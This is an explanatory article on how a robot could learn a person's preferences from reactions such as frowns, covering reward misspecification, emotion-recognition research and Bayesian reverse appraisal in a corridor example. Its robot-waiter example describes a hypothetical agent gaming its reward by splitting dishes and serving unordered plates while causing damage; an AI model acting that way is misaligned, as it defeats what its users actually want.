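# Inferring a person's reward from their expressions: how a robot could learn that bumping into people is impolite

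## What it means to learn a reward from people's reactions

When a machine learns a reward from human reactions, it uses a person's response to its behavior, such as a frown, a sigh or a step back, to work out what that person would have liked it to do instead. This matters more as robots leave the factory, where they work in cages and their owners can judge them by speed and finished parts. In a kitchen or an office, success depends on the preferences of whoever is there, and Candon (2026) argues in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* that designers often cannot know those preferences in advance.

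Suppose an office building has a delivery robot whose designers reward it for speed. It takes the shortest path down a corridor and bumps into Ana, who frowns, steps aside and walks on. Nobody instructed the robot not to bump into people, and Ana doesn't explain, so the robot can learn only from her reaction and when it happened.

To learn from Ana's frown how to behave better, the robot has to make several inferences, and any of them could be wrong. It first has to infer that she is annoyed, though she could also be concentrating or reacting to a bright light. Inferring a preference from her annoyance is harder. She may mind the contact, the fright, the coffee on her sleeve or having robots in the corridor at all, or she may still be cross about a phone call. Depending on the cause, the right response could be to keep a wider berth, slow down at corners, stay out of the corridor or change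 nothing. The robot then has to turn the preference into a reward function, which here means a numerical penalty for bumping into her. So far it has learned only about Ana. To learn a social norm, it would also need to know whether Ben and the cleaner would mind, and whether people in the building expect one another not to barge. It is a further, ethical question whether bumping into people is wrong, even when they are too polite to frown.

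### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is anything that takes in a situation and chooses actions, in this case the robot and its software. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A reward function gives a number to each situation or action, and the agent's task is to make the total as large as it can over time. Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a good policy by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2020) argues that reinforcement learning suits social robots because interaction is central to both.

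The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$ (where the robot is, where the people are, what it is carrying), a set of actions $A$, a function $T$ for the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards worth less than earlier ones. If the agent receives rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on, its return is

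$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Many learning methods get there by keeping a running estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning, which turns up in several of the experiments below, corrects that estimate after every step. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, give the rule as

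$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where $s'$ is the state the agent has landed in and $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the reward was a sensible one to begin with.

Suppose the robot earns 10 on delivery, with $\gamma$ at 0.95 per second. The straight line through Ana takes 20 seconds and returns $10 \times 0.95^{20}$, or about 3.58. The way round her takes 24 seconds and returns about 2.92, so a robot that calculates correctly goes through Ana. Now add a penalty of 1 for a bump that happens 12 seconds into the trip. Discounting shrinks the penalty to 0.54, the return drops to 3.04, and the robot still goes through her. The detour has the higher return only if the penalty is more than about 1.23. The robot therefore needs to learn roughly how much Ana disliked the bump compared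 with how much everyone likes fast deliveries, not just that she disliked it.

### What a hand-written reward leaves out

A designer could fix the bumping by adding a large penalty for it, but would also have to list everything else the robot should avoid, and that list gets long. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot waiter that earns a reward of 1 for each dish it serves, with discounting so that it hurries. The robot may track dirt and oil across the furniture even if it could clean itself, because cleaning earns nothing and takes time. It may knock over a cabinet of wine bottles on the way. If the electricity fails, it will keep trying to serve. It may also bring empty plates or dishes that nobody ordered, or split one dish into several to raise the count.

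Shah and Krasheninnikov stress that even a perfectly reliable robot would have these incentives, because they come from the reward itself and not from a malfunction. In their account, designers get the reward wrong because people have an enormous number of preferences about things staying as they are, and hardly notice them because the world nearly always satisfies them. Nobody thinks to specify, for example, that the wine cabinet should remain upright.

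One popular fix is to penalise the robot for any change it makes to its surroundings beyond the task. That might protect the furniture and the bottles, but it does nothing about the split dishes, and it also penalises changes that people want. A robot told to fetch coffee might buy a cup to avoid having an "impact" on the coffee machine. The penalty would also work poorly in the corridor. After the collision, Ana is half a metre to the left and in a worse mood, and a measure that tracks objects and their positions would register almost no change.

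Researchers therefore came to distinguish the reward that a designer wrote down from the hidden reward, which is the function that would describe what people actually want. The basic model treats the two as the same. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) formalises the hidden reward by replacing $R$ with $R^{\mathcal{H}}$, a function that belongs to a human and that the agent cannot observe. The agent observes the human instead, and the model adds a function for how probable each observation is, given what the agent has done and what the human wants. The agent's score still depends on $R^{\mathcal{H}}$, so the agent has to treat Ana's face as evidence about what it is trying to maximise.

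### Feedback that people mean to give, and feedback that they don't

Ana could have pressed a red button on the robot's lid, or said "keep to the left". Candon calls this explicit feedback: a person communicates directly, intending to guide the robot. Implicit feedback is what people give off during an interaction without that intent. According to Candon, someone has to infer the meaning of implicit feedback, while the meaning of explicit feedback is apparent.

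For a fixed amount of feedback, explicit feedback is therefore probably better than reactions. Cui and colleagues expect reactions to carry less information per minute than deliberate teaching and to be harder to interpret. But people do little deliberate teaching, because stopping to rate a robot interrupts their work. They react without being asked, and scowl at robot vacuum cleaners whether or not anything is learning from the scowl. In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues imagine a home assistant that detects a frustrated tone of voice and treats it as a negative incentive, so that it stops repeating whatever caused the frustration and the user never has to train it. This may be the case in the literature most similar to Ana's.

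Feedback is explicit when a person intends it to teach and implicit when they don't, so a facial expression can be either. Cui and colleagues note that several earlier experiments asked participants to teach an agent with their facial expressions, and a smile produced on request to train a machine is explicit feedback. Other researchers sort feedback by channel. *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback*, a study of how a serving robot should position itself and approach a customer, counts an estimate of the customer's facial affect as implicit reward and the customer's spoken response as explicit. This is convenient for engineering, but it can be unclear whether a spoken response is meant to teach. If Ana snaps "watch it!", she may be teaching the robot or may just be startled, and she might not be able to say which.

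### Other evidence about what people want

People's reactions are one of many sources from which a robot can learn a reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches a person do the task and infers a reward function that the person's behaviour would roughly maximise. The robot can also show someone two possible movements and ask which is better. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) puts these and several less obvious sources in one framework. It treats the reward a designer specifies as only evidence about the intended reward, and treats almost anything else people do around a robot the same way. For example, if someone lunges for the off switch, the robot should conclude that whatever it was about to do has a very low reward, and should remember this on later occasions.

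Physical corrections are a well-developed case. Most robots that share a space with people respond to a push roughly like a spring, giving way and then returning to their original path when the person lets go. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) describes a robot that treats the push as information. It bends its planned path around the point of the push to estimate the path the person would have preferred. It then compares the two paths on features such as distance from the table or from the person, and shifts the weights in its objective towards the difference. Ten participants tried it on three household tasks in which the robot began with a wrong objective, such as carrying a cup without regard to tilt. Learning from the pushes beat the spring-like baseline on task performance, effort and interaction time. The study was small, and the participants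 had come to correct the robot, but it shows how much information a push contains. That information includes a direction, which Ana's frown lacks, so the robot can't infer from the frown alone whether to go left, slow down or wait.

Shah and Krasheninnikov get evidence from the state of a room, with no human present. Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase that is still intact. If Alice had been indifferent to the vase, she would probably have knocked it over at some point, and if she had wanted it broken, it would be broken, so she presumably cares about keeping it whole. Their algorithm formalizes this by inferring which reward functions would have made the room's present state likely if Alice had been acting on them for some time. The inference is weaker when the vase is far from anywhere Alice walks, because it would then be intact even if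 she didn't care about it.

This method would not work in the corridor, because people who avoid bumping into one another leave no physical trace. Demonstrations would work better, because the robot could watch how colleagues give way to each other, although people may want more room from a robot than from a colleague. The designers could also survey people. Robohub's *What should a robot do* describes a mail-delivery robot at a lift whose designers had survey respondents rank four possible behaviours in each of several situations, and then rewarded the learning program for matching the rankings. A survey gives clear answers, but the designers have to think of each situation first, and the robot waiter's problems came from situations that had been forgotten. A person's frown can give the robot feedback in situations the designers forgot.

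### From reward buttons to untaught reactions

Training a machine by approval and disapproval borrows from animal training, where a trainer marks good behaviour with a clicker. An early software version was Cobot, an agent in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. Users could type commands to reward or punish it for actions such as proposing a topic of conversation. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) reports that 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments in five months. Thomaz and Breazeal later built an interface that let a person add rewards to those from the task itself, and *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the agent learned faster with the extra reward. Broekens (2007) introduced facial expressions as feedback, with a simulated robot that took positive expressions as reward and negative ones as punishment.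 According to Moerland and colleagues, the robot learned faster in a simple grid world than an agent without this feedback.

TAMER, the best-known system of this period, used buttons again. Brad Knox, who developed it with Peter Stone in 2009, recalls in O'Reilly's *Brad Knox on creating a strong illusion of life* that the question behind this line of research was what happens if the person giving reward and punishment knows nothing about computer science. TAMER agents learned a model of the human's reward and needed no other reward. In one test, people taught an agent to play *Mountain Car*, a standard control problem, by pressing a button. People press late, so Knox and Stone spread the credit for each press over the preceding moments according to a model of human reaction times. Frowns also come late, and they are harder to learn from because, unlike button presses, they aren't always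 about the agent.

Research on unsolicited reactions increased around 2016, when Gordon and colleagues used children's facial expressions as a reward for a robot tutor, to keep the children engaged. A year later, Moerland and colleagues called the literature on emotion as a teaching signal limited and left open whether emotions would be viable for this purpose. Jaques and colleagues then found some evidence that they could be. They recorded the faces of 28 people looking at 334 computer-generated sketches and adjusted the drawing program towards sketches predicted to please viewers. In a blind comparison, new viewers preferred the adjusted program's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times. The result is clear, but this was an easy version of the problem because the system only had to please the viewer, which took one or two inferences.

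Cui and colleagues moved to an agent with a task, and told participants only that the recordings of their reactions were for research. Candon's dissertation has since combined the two kinds of feedback in a pizza-making task, where a robot learns a person's preferences from both button presses and what the person does with the ingredients. The combination gave better estimates of those preferences in simulation, and a trial with 21 people showed a similar trend.

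## What a face, a voice or a posture shows about annoyance

The robot first infers from Ana's lowered brow, her step to the side and perhaps a sharp breath that she is annoyed. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much anyone can conclude from such evidence, and even the more optimistic ones report figures that should make the robot cautious about a single frown.

### Annoyance and the states that look like it

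An emotion is a fairly brief state in which a person feels some way about an event, usually with changes in the body and a readiness to act. Psychologists disagree about any stricter definition. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the evidence on faces, treats a word like "anger" as the name of a category whose instances differ in how the face moves, what the body does and how unpleasant the state is. An expression is an outward sign, such as a frown or a step back. Psychologists also disagree about whether these signs express an inner state, as the word suggests.

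Annoyance is mild displeasure, often at something that gets in the way or keeps happening. Anger is stronger and usually includes blame, so Ana could be annoyed by a robot without thinking that it had wronged her. Surprise requires only that she didn't expect the event, and it can be pleasant. Pain is a bodily sensation, and a heavy robot could easily cause it. People also often lower their brows when they concentrate, though concentration isn't an emotion. In The Wall Street Journal's *Think AI Can Perceive Emotion?*, Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist who led the review, imagines a job candidate who scowls while thinking about a question. In her example, an AI model classifies the scowl as anger, and the interviewers reject the candidate as too quick to anger.

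Few studies measure annoyance itself. Most of the research concerns anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, so the figures below are for anger or for frustration, which is what people feel when something blocks them. Annoyance is milder than anger, and its outward signs are probably fainter. (Psychologists also tend to use "scowl" for the lowered brow of anger and "frown" for a sad face. Ana's frown is a scowl in their vocabulary.)

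### The case that faces reveal feelings

Darwin sorted emotional expressions into six groups. A century later the psychologist Paul Ekman settled on a similar six, and *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* reports his claim that people recognise them universally. On this basic-emotion view, each emotion has a typical pattern of facial movement, called a prototype, and real expressions vary around it. If an angry person smiles, on this theory, the smile comes from something separate from the anger, such as a learned rule about when to hide feelings.

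Ekman and Wallace Friesen also gave the field its notation, the Facial Action Coding System. It divides what a face does into action units, each of which is a visible movement that one muscle or a group of muscles produces. The system only describes movement, and a coder can use it without believing anything about emotion. These are some of the proposed prototypes:

| Emotion | Action units | Movements |
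|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4, 5, 7, 23 | brow lowered, upper lids raised, lids tightened, lips tightened |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 15, 17 | inner brow raised, brow lowered, lip corners down, chin raised |
| Surprise | 1, 2, 5, 26 | inner and outer brow raised, upper lids raised, jaw dropped |
| Happiness | 6, 12 | cheeks raised, lip corners pulled up |

Anger and sadness share a lowered brow, and anger and surprise share raised upper eyelids. Even if the prototypes were right, a robot that detected only Ana's lowered brow would have trouble telling whether she was angry or sad.

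The traditional evidence comes from asking people to label the emotions in photographs. Adults give the expected label to about 80% of a standard set. But the people in these photographs are posing, and the viewers usually choose from a short list of emotion words. Barrett and colleagues argue that the list inflates agreement, because viewers can't answer "puzzled" if it isn't an option. When experimenters replaced stories about anger with stories about determination or puzzlement, participants matched scowling faces to those too.

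Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner accept that faces carry information about specific emotions, but they don't limit those emotions to six. For *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Brooks, Kim and colleagues had 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions from 4,659 photographs and rate what each one conveyed. Using a neural network, they found 28 separate dimensions of meaning. These dimensions describe what people take faces to mean, which could differ from what the person making the face feels.

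In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) tested how well facial expressions predict reported feelings. Participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, watched short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes, recorded their faces by webcam and reported what they felt. The team collected 45,231 reactions to 2,185 videos, then trained models to use viewers' faces to predict the average feeling reported for each video. The predictions correlated with the reports at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan with many faces per video, but at 0.26 and 0.14 with only one.

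The higher figures are good evidence that faces and feelings go together. The lower ones matter more in the corridor, where the robot sees one face after one collision. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation. It also describes the average viewer's feelings, while the robot has to infer Ana's. In a separate analysis, Cowen and colleagues found that about 70% of what expressions explained about people's reported feelings was specific to the individual. The participants' faces may also have been easier to read than Ana's, because they were told to use their faces expressively after people in a pilot said they had been holding back. Even then, anger and sadness fell on the same dimension, so the models could not cleanly separate them.

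### How often angry people scowl

A scowl is a good sign of anger only if angry people usually scowl and people who aren't angry usually don't. Barrett and colleagues call these properties reliability and specificity. For reliability, they cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. Across the six emotions, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% by emotion. Barrett told The Verge that the figure for anger was less than 30%, and that people often scowl when they aren't angry.

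Much less is known about specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make the face without having the emotion. This is a serious gap because that rate affects how much a robot can learn from a scowl. Suppose that bumping into people annoys 60% of them, that a quarter of annoyed people scowl, and that 5% of people who aren't annoyed scowl anyway. If the robot bumps into someone and sees a scowl, the probability that the person is annoyed rises from 60% to 88%. If 15% of people who aren't annoyed scowl, it rises only to 71%.

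Calm faces are a bigger problem. With the original numbers, a bumped person who doesn't scowl still has a 54% chance of being annoyed, so the robot learns almost nothing from a calm face. If it counted every calm face as approval, it would conclude that most people don't mind being bumped into. Scowls are also weak evidence without a bump. If a passer-by whom the robot never touched has a 2% chance of being annoyed with it, a scowl raises that to just 9%. Most of the robot's confidence about Ana therefore comes from knowing that it has just hit her.

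This fits the view of Barrett and colleagues that facial movements carry meaning, but that the meaning depends on the situation and the person much more than the prototypes allow, and a scowl is one expression of anger among many. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors posing for a range of emotional scenarios, and found reliability and specificity well below what an observer would need to infer emotions with confidence in everyday life. If people whose job is to convey emotion don't consistently use the prototypes, office workers in a corridor probably won't either.

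*Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a review of Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, argues that the two camps contradict each other much less than they suppose, and that each is right to reject the view it attributes to the other. Keltner, who belongs to the basic-emotion tradition, has written that no set of muscle movements corresponds one to one with an emotion. The remaining disagreement is partly about theory, such as whether each emotion has a core pattern that other processes modify. A robot designer can set much of that aside, because both sides' data show a real link between expression and emotion, though a weak one for a single face.

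### Faces as moves in an exchange

Crivelli and Fridlund (2018), in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, reject the assumption, shared by the other two positions, that facial displays express an inner state. On their account, people use these displays to influence what someone else does next. People smile to invite the other person to play or be friendly, pout to ask for help, and scowl to press the other person to give way.

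Their best evidence concerns timing. In one observational study, bowlers smiled when they turned to face their companions, not when they made a strike. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won medal matches, about a fifth produced the smile that the basic-emotion view predicts, and interacting with the audience predicted it better than winning did. In another experiment, people stepped out of a laboratory into a bright green room where there had been a bare corridor. Those with friends showed more surprise on their faces than those alone or with strangers, but didn't report feeling more surprised.

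People also scowl when they are alone. Crivelli and Fridlund answer that they still have an audience in mind, and that people treat pets, crashing computers and drinks machines as audiences too. Experiments partly support this, since people's faces change when they merely believe that someone elsewhere is watching the same film. But if any object or memory can count as an audience, it is hard to think of a face that would contradict the theory. Crivelli and Fridlund make much the same complaint about Ekman's display rules, which also explain exceptions after the fact.

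If they are right about Ana, her scowl is pressure on the robot to get out of the way. This could be more useful to the robot than a report of her feelings, because it relates directly to what she wants the robot to do. But the scowl would also depend on things unrelated to how much she minds. She might scowl more with Ben beside her, or not scowl at all if she thinks a robot won't understand.

Crivelli and Fridlund describe a project that used this approach with a robot. People taught the robot the names of objects while a camera recorded them, and the researchers labelled each clip by whether the robot had just got a name right or wrong, so nobody had to decide what the teacher felt. A system fitted to each person's face then distinguished success from failure about as well as human observers did on average. The delivery robot could similarly learn what people's faces look like after collisions.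 But it would need another way to learn that a collision counts as a failure, whereas the researchers in the naming task already knew which answers were wrong.

### People who smile when they are frustrated

Annoyed people may often show nothing. They can also appear to show the opposite of what they feel, as Hoque and Picard (2011) found in *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight*.

Hoque and Picard ran two experiments. In the first, a cartoon figure on a screen asked 15 employees of a large company to describe a frustrating experience and then a delightful one, and encouraged them to show their feelings in their face and voice. In the second, 27 graduate students filled in a web form designed to be infuriating. It asked for the date without specifying a format, then rejected the answer. It required at least 500 characters of autobiography and disabled copying and pasting, so participants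 couldn't save their text between attempts. A large timer ran throughout, next to a false claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. Participants then faced a series of nearly unsolvable CAPTCHAs. Finally, the form asked them to look into the camera and explain why they had been slower than nearly everyone else. Later they watched a video of a laughing baby and told a funny story, which were meant to elicit delight.

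In a study by Hoque and Picard, close to 90% of the people who were really frustrated smiled, compared with about 10% of those acting frustration. Hoque and Picard trained five kinds of classifier to tell frustration, delight and neutral clips apart. The best was right 88.23% of the time on the acted clips and 48.1% on the natural ones, where answering "neutral" every time would have scored about 38%. Twelve people also tried to sort eight still images of smiles into frustrated and delighted, and none did better than chance.

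The study was small, and acting wasn't the only difference between the two groups. One group recalled an old frustration, while the other, all MIT students, had just been through a new one. Hoque and Picard suggest that the students may have smiled out of politeness or to cope, though they note that each was alone in the room. Crivelli and Fridlund would presumably reply that the camera was an audience of a sort, since the clips came from the moment when participants were explaining themselves to it.

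Still, the result is a problem even for a robot that only tries to judge whether a person's state is pleasant or unpleasant, without telling annoyance from anger or sadness. That judgement would be enough for a crude reward, and Barrett and colleagues report that people across quite different cultures can make it from posed faces. But a robot that takes smiles as a sign of pleasure would have classed most of the frustrated students as happy with the form. If Ana gives the robot a tight smile as she steps aside, it may record the collision as a success.

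Timing may help distinguish the two kinds of smile. Smiles of delight tended to build gradually to a peak, while polite smiles came as spikes, sometimes right at the start of a complaint. The classifiers in the first study lost this information because they averaged each clip into a single set of numbers. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) later studied the timing in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*. A few people, however, smiled in much the same pattern whether they were frustrated or delighted.

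### How machines read the cues

Software that reads faces usually finds the face in each video frame, measures its movements, and maps them to a label or a score. Hoque and Picard's system, for instance, tracked 22 points around the eyes, brows, nose and mouth and computed the distances between them.

Measurement of facial movements has improved a great deal. Human coders need weeks of training and work frame by frame. Barrett and colleagues report that software matches them more than 90% of the time on well-lit, front-facing, posed images, but it does worse on everyday ones. In a 2017 competition, 38 programs trained on a million images were less than 83% accurate on everyday faces that experts had coded. They scored below 0.65 out of 1 on a stricter measure, which combines the share of movements a program finds with the share of its detections that are right. Newer systems probably do better,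 but even if the robot measured Ana's brow perfectly, it would still have to work out what a lowered brow means.

Other cues can help with that. Software can extract pitch, loudness, rhythm and pauses from a voice, and Hoque and Picard added 15 such features to their 25 facial ones. Head movement and gaze help show what a reaction is about, since a scowl at the robot is better evidence of annoyance with it than a scowl at a phone. The robot can use its wall-avoidance sensors to measure how far and how fast Ana steps back, although people also step aside just to get past things. Current multimodal models take in images, sound and text together, so they could use the coffee on Ana's sleeve as well as her face. This should be an advantage if context matters as much as Barrett and colleagues think, but a model trained on people's guesses about others' feelings may reproduce their mistakes.

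Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or neural measurement that consistently identifies a particular emotion. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance, which changes with sweat, can rise, fall or stay the same. Electrodes on the scalp can, however, pick up a small change in voltage within about half a second when people notice an error, their own or someone else's. Researchers have used these error-related potentials to correct and train robots. The signal is fast and involuntary, but it is faint, and Ana would have to wear an electrode cap around the office. It also indicates only that something went wrong in her view, not how much she minded.

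The answers from all these methods are hard to check. Researchers generally judge what someone felt by asking them, asking observers, or assuming that the situation had its intended effect. When a company advertises an emotion reader as 90% accurate, the figure usually measures agreement with one of these judgements, and it's worth finding out which.

### Accuracy in different groups

A single accuracy figure can also hide large differences between groups of people. Cowen and colleagues trained a model on American faces and feelings and applied it to Japanese faces. The correlation between its predictions and what Japanese participants reported was 0.01, compared with 0.80 for a model trained in Japan. The loss was smaller in the other direction. On American faces, the Japanese-trained model reached 0.54, compared with 0.70 for the American one.

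Most of the gap came from differences in how intense the expressions were. Expressions of joy, disgust and amusement were over 60% more pronounced in the North American and European sample. When the team rescaled each country's expressions to that country's own average and spread, the American model's correlation in Japan rose from 0.01 to 0.67. This is encouraging, because rescaling is easy if designers know they need to do it. However, the Japanese sample had only 61 people, and everyone in the study had a webcam and an account on an online work platform.

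Rescaling wouldn't help where the same movement means something else in another culture. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed gasp, Ekman's face of fear, as a threat. When researchers asked Hadza people in Tanzania to describe faces in their own words, 65% described the scowl with a word for anger, but they often used it for other unpleasant faces too. Some participants in small-scale societies said the person was "looking" instead of naming a feeling.

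Within one office, the differences between individuals may matter more. For a few of Hoque and Picard's participants, the strength of the smile alone separated frustration from delight, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers averaged all the participants together. A robot that meets Ana every day could in principle learn her own habits, including how much she scowls when she is only thinking. But it would need some examples where it already knew she was annoyed, and she would have to tell it.

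## Working out what the person minds

Even if the robot is right that Ana is annoyed, it doesn't know what annoyed her. To narrow down the possible causes, it has to combine the frown with what it knows about the event and about what people generally want.

### Appraisal and reverse appraisal

Appraisal theory is a family of psychological theories in which emotions come from how a person evaluates, or appraises, an event against their goals and expectations. The same event can therefore produce different emotions. *What Do You Care About* (Luo, Dastani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dessert, which pleases children and distresses people with diabetes. Theorists differ on what an appraisal covers. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) lists some common elements, including whether the person got what she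 wanted, who caused the event and with what intention, whether she could influence it, and how likely it was. If Ana was late for a meeting, the bump got in the way of a goal. If she had watched the robot steer round people all week, it was also unexpected.

In reverse appraisal, an observer who knows what happened and how someone felt about it works out what that person wanted or expected. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) gives the example of someone who receives a gift and looks surprised and happy. The gift was probably unexpected and wanted. An observer who didn't know about the gift could tell from the same face only that something nice had happened.

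The method depends on appraisals being correlated with emotions. Houlihan and colleagues cite a study of 6,000 real-life events in which people rated 25 aspects of the appraisal. A classifier using these ratings was right 51% of the time about which of 14 emotions the person had reported, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Appraisals are therefore very informative about emotions, but a robot that knew all of Ana's appraisals would still often name the wrong emotion.

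### The Bayesian form

Ong and colleagues write reverse appraisal as an application of Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of some evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Let $o$ be the event, $x$ the expression, $e$ the emotion, $d$ what the person desires and $b$ what she believes. Then

$$P(d, b \mid o, x) \propto P(d, b) \sum_e P(e \mid d, b, o)\, P(x \mid e)$$

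The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The robot calculates the right-hand side for every combination of desire and belief, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

$P(d,b)$ is the prior, or how plausible those desires and beliefs were before the robot saw any reaction. $P(e \mid d,b,o)$ is the appraisal, or how likely someone with those desires and beliefs would be to feel this emotion after this event. $P(x \mid e)$, covered in the previous section, is how likely the emotion is to produce this expression. The robot never sees the emotion, so it multiplies the last two factors for each emotion Ana could be having and adds up the results. This keeps it from treating every smile as approval, since frustrated people often smile too.

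The appraisal factor is probably the hardest to fill in. Ong and colleagues studied it by asking people how a gambler would feel after various results. The answers depended on the amount won and on how it compared with the gamble's average payout, and people expected a shortfall to affect the gambler more strongly than a surplus. If expectations matter as much in corridors, staff whom the robot has been bumping into for months may react less than a visitor who minds just as much, because the staff have come to expect it. A robot that ignored expectations would conclude that the staff didn't mind.

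### The corridor in numbers

The robot considers three possibilities: Ana minds contact, she minds delay, or she is upset about something unrelated to the robot. First the robot bumps into her, which also delays her, and she frowns. Later it blocks her way without touching her, and she doesn't frown. The numbers below are invented, and to keep the arithmetic short, they leave out the emotions that connect what she minds to whether she frowns.

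| What Ana minds | Prior | Chance of a frown after the bump | Probability after the frown | Chance of no frown when blocked | Probability after no frown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Delay | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Something else | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.12 |

For the bump, the robot multiplies each prior by the chance of a frown and gets 0.32, 0.18 and 0.06, which add up to 0.56. Dividing each product by 0.56 gives the new probabilities. It treats these as the priors for the next event and repeats the calculation. (The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

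Delay was still a serious possibility after the frown, because the bump involved both contact and delay. Most of the evidence for telling them apart came from Ana's calm face during the second event. Someone who minds delay would frown at being blocked 60% of the time, while someone who minds only contact would frown 10% of the time, so her not frowning is evidence against delay. A robot that recorded only frowns would have stayed at 0.57.

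The robot can learn more from a missing reaction when people are more expressive, and Ana is very expressive in the table. If she frowned at being blocked only 20% of the time when she minds delay, 5% when she minds contact and 10% when she is upset about something else, her calm face would raise the probability that she minds contact only from 0.57 to 0.61. With people who rarely show annoyance, the robot would need many encounters to learn what it appears to learn from two in the table.

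### The dropped cup of coffee

Luo and colleagues handle the same problem with logic instead of probabilities. In their example, a robot sees its user drop a cup of coffee and become distressed. They call this an "incomplete" emotion, because the robot knows what set it off but not whether the user minds what happened to the cup or to the coffee. Later the user drops an empty cup and isn't distressed. The robot concludes that she doesn't care about the cup, so she must have been upset about the coffee.

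The definitions of emotions depend on what a person values and believes. A person is joyful about an action with respect to $v$ if she values $v$ and believes that $v$ is true now but was false before the action. Incomplete joy requires only that some $v$ on a finite list meets these conditions. Distress would presumably work in reverse, with the person believing that the action took away something she values.

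To decide which value it was, the robot builds arguments and checks which ones survive attack. From the first accident, it builds one argument that the user values the cup and another that she values the coffee. These attack each other, because the method allows only one value per emotion, and at this stage the robot accepts neither. From the empty cup, it builds what Luo and colleagues call a blocking argument, which concludes that the user doesn't value the cup because dropping a cup usually has a certain consequence for the cup and she showed no distress. Nothing attacks the blocking argument, so it defeats the argument for the cup. That leaves nothing attacking the argument for the coffee, so the robot accepts it, at least until a new observation produces another argument.

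In the corridor example, this approach gives the same answer as the table. The bump is equally good evidence that Ana minds contact and that she minds delay, but her calm face when blocked rules out delay, which leaves contact. The designers don't have to invent any probabilities, and the robot could explain its conclusion to Ana in a sentence.

This method rules out delay completely after one calm face, whereas the Bayesian robot still gives it a probability of 0.18. Ruling it out seems too strict, because the user may have been distressed about the empty cup without showing it. The method also allows only one value per emotion, so it cannot represent someone who cares about both the cup and the coffee. The corridor table has the same fault, though a fourth row for "both" would fix it. Luo and colleagues propose their method but do not test it on people.

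### How people make the inference

People begin to infer desires from emotions as toddlers. In 1997, Repacholi and Gopnik had an adult show pleasure at a food that the child disliked, such as broccoli. *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018) summarises the result: 14-month-olds did not infer that the adult liked the food, while 18-month-olds did. The older children understood that someone else could want what they didn't. A delivery robot needs a similar understanding, because its designers reward it for speed and Ana may not care about speed.

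Inferring what a person believes from their expressions is harder than inferring what they want. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, tested 122 children with an average age of five. When a character's expression stayed the same before and after an outcome, the children could tell what the character wanted, but not consistently what she had believed.

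Wu, Baker and colleagues found a similar gap in adults. Participants read about Grace, who learns that a plane has crashed on a route that her colleague John often flies. She wants John either to live or to die, and she believes either that he was on that plane or that he was on a safe one. Participants learned whether John survived, saw a photograph of Grace's face when she found out, and rated the four combinations of desire and belief. The 52 people who saw only this photograph mostly worked out what Grace wanted but not what she had believed. Another 57 also saw her face while she was waiting to find out, and they worked out both. If her face changed from pleased to upset, they inferred that she had expected a different outcome. The delivery robot could use the same cue by keeping the few seconds of video before each bump. If Ana looked relaxed as it approached and frowned afterwards,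 she probably expected it to go round her.

In a different scenario, Grace causes the event herself by putting an unlabelled white powder in John's coffee. She believes either that it is sugar or that it is poison. When her face and her action suggested different beliefs, participants tended to rely on the action. In one case, John lives and Grace looks pleased and surprised, as she might if she had wanted him to live but thought the powder was poison. Participants inferred instead that she had thought it was sugar, because people don't usually give poison to someone they want to live. Assuming that people act sensibly often helps, but Wu and colleagues point out that the assumption fails in cases of coercion, addiction or compulsion. It could also mislead the robot. If Ana steps into its path, she may not have seen it, so the robot shouldn't conclude that she doesn't mind being hit.

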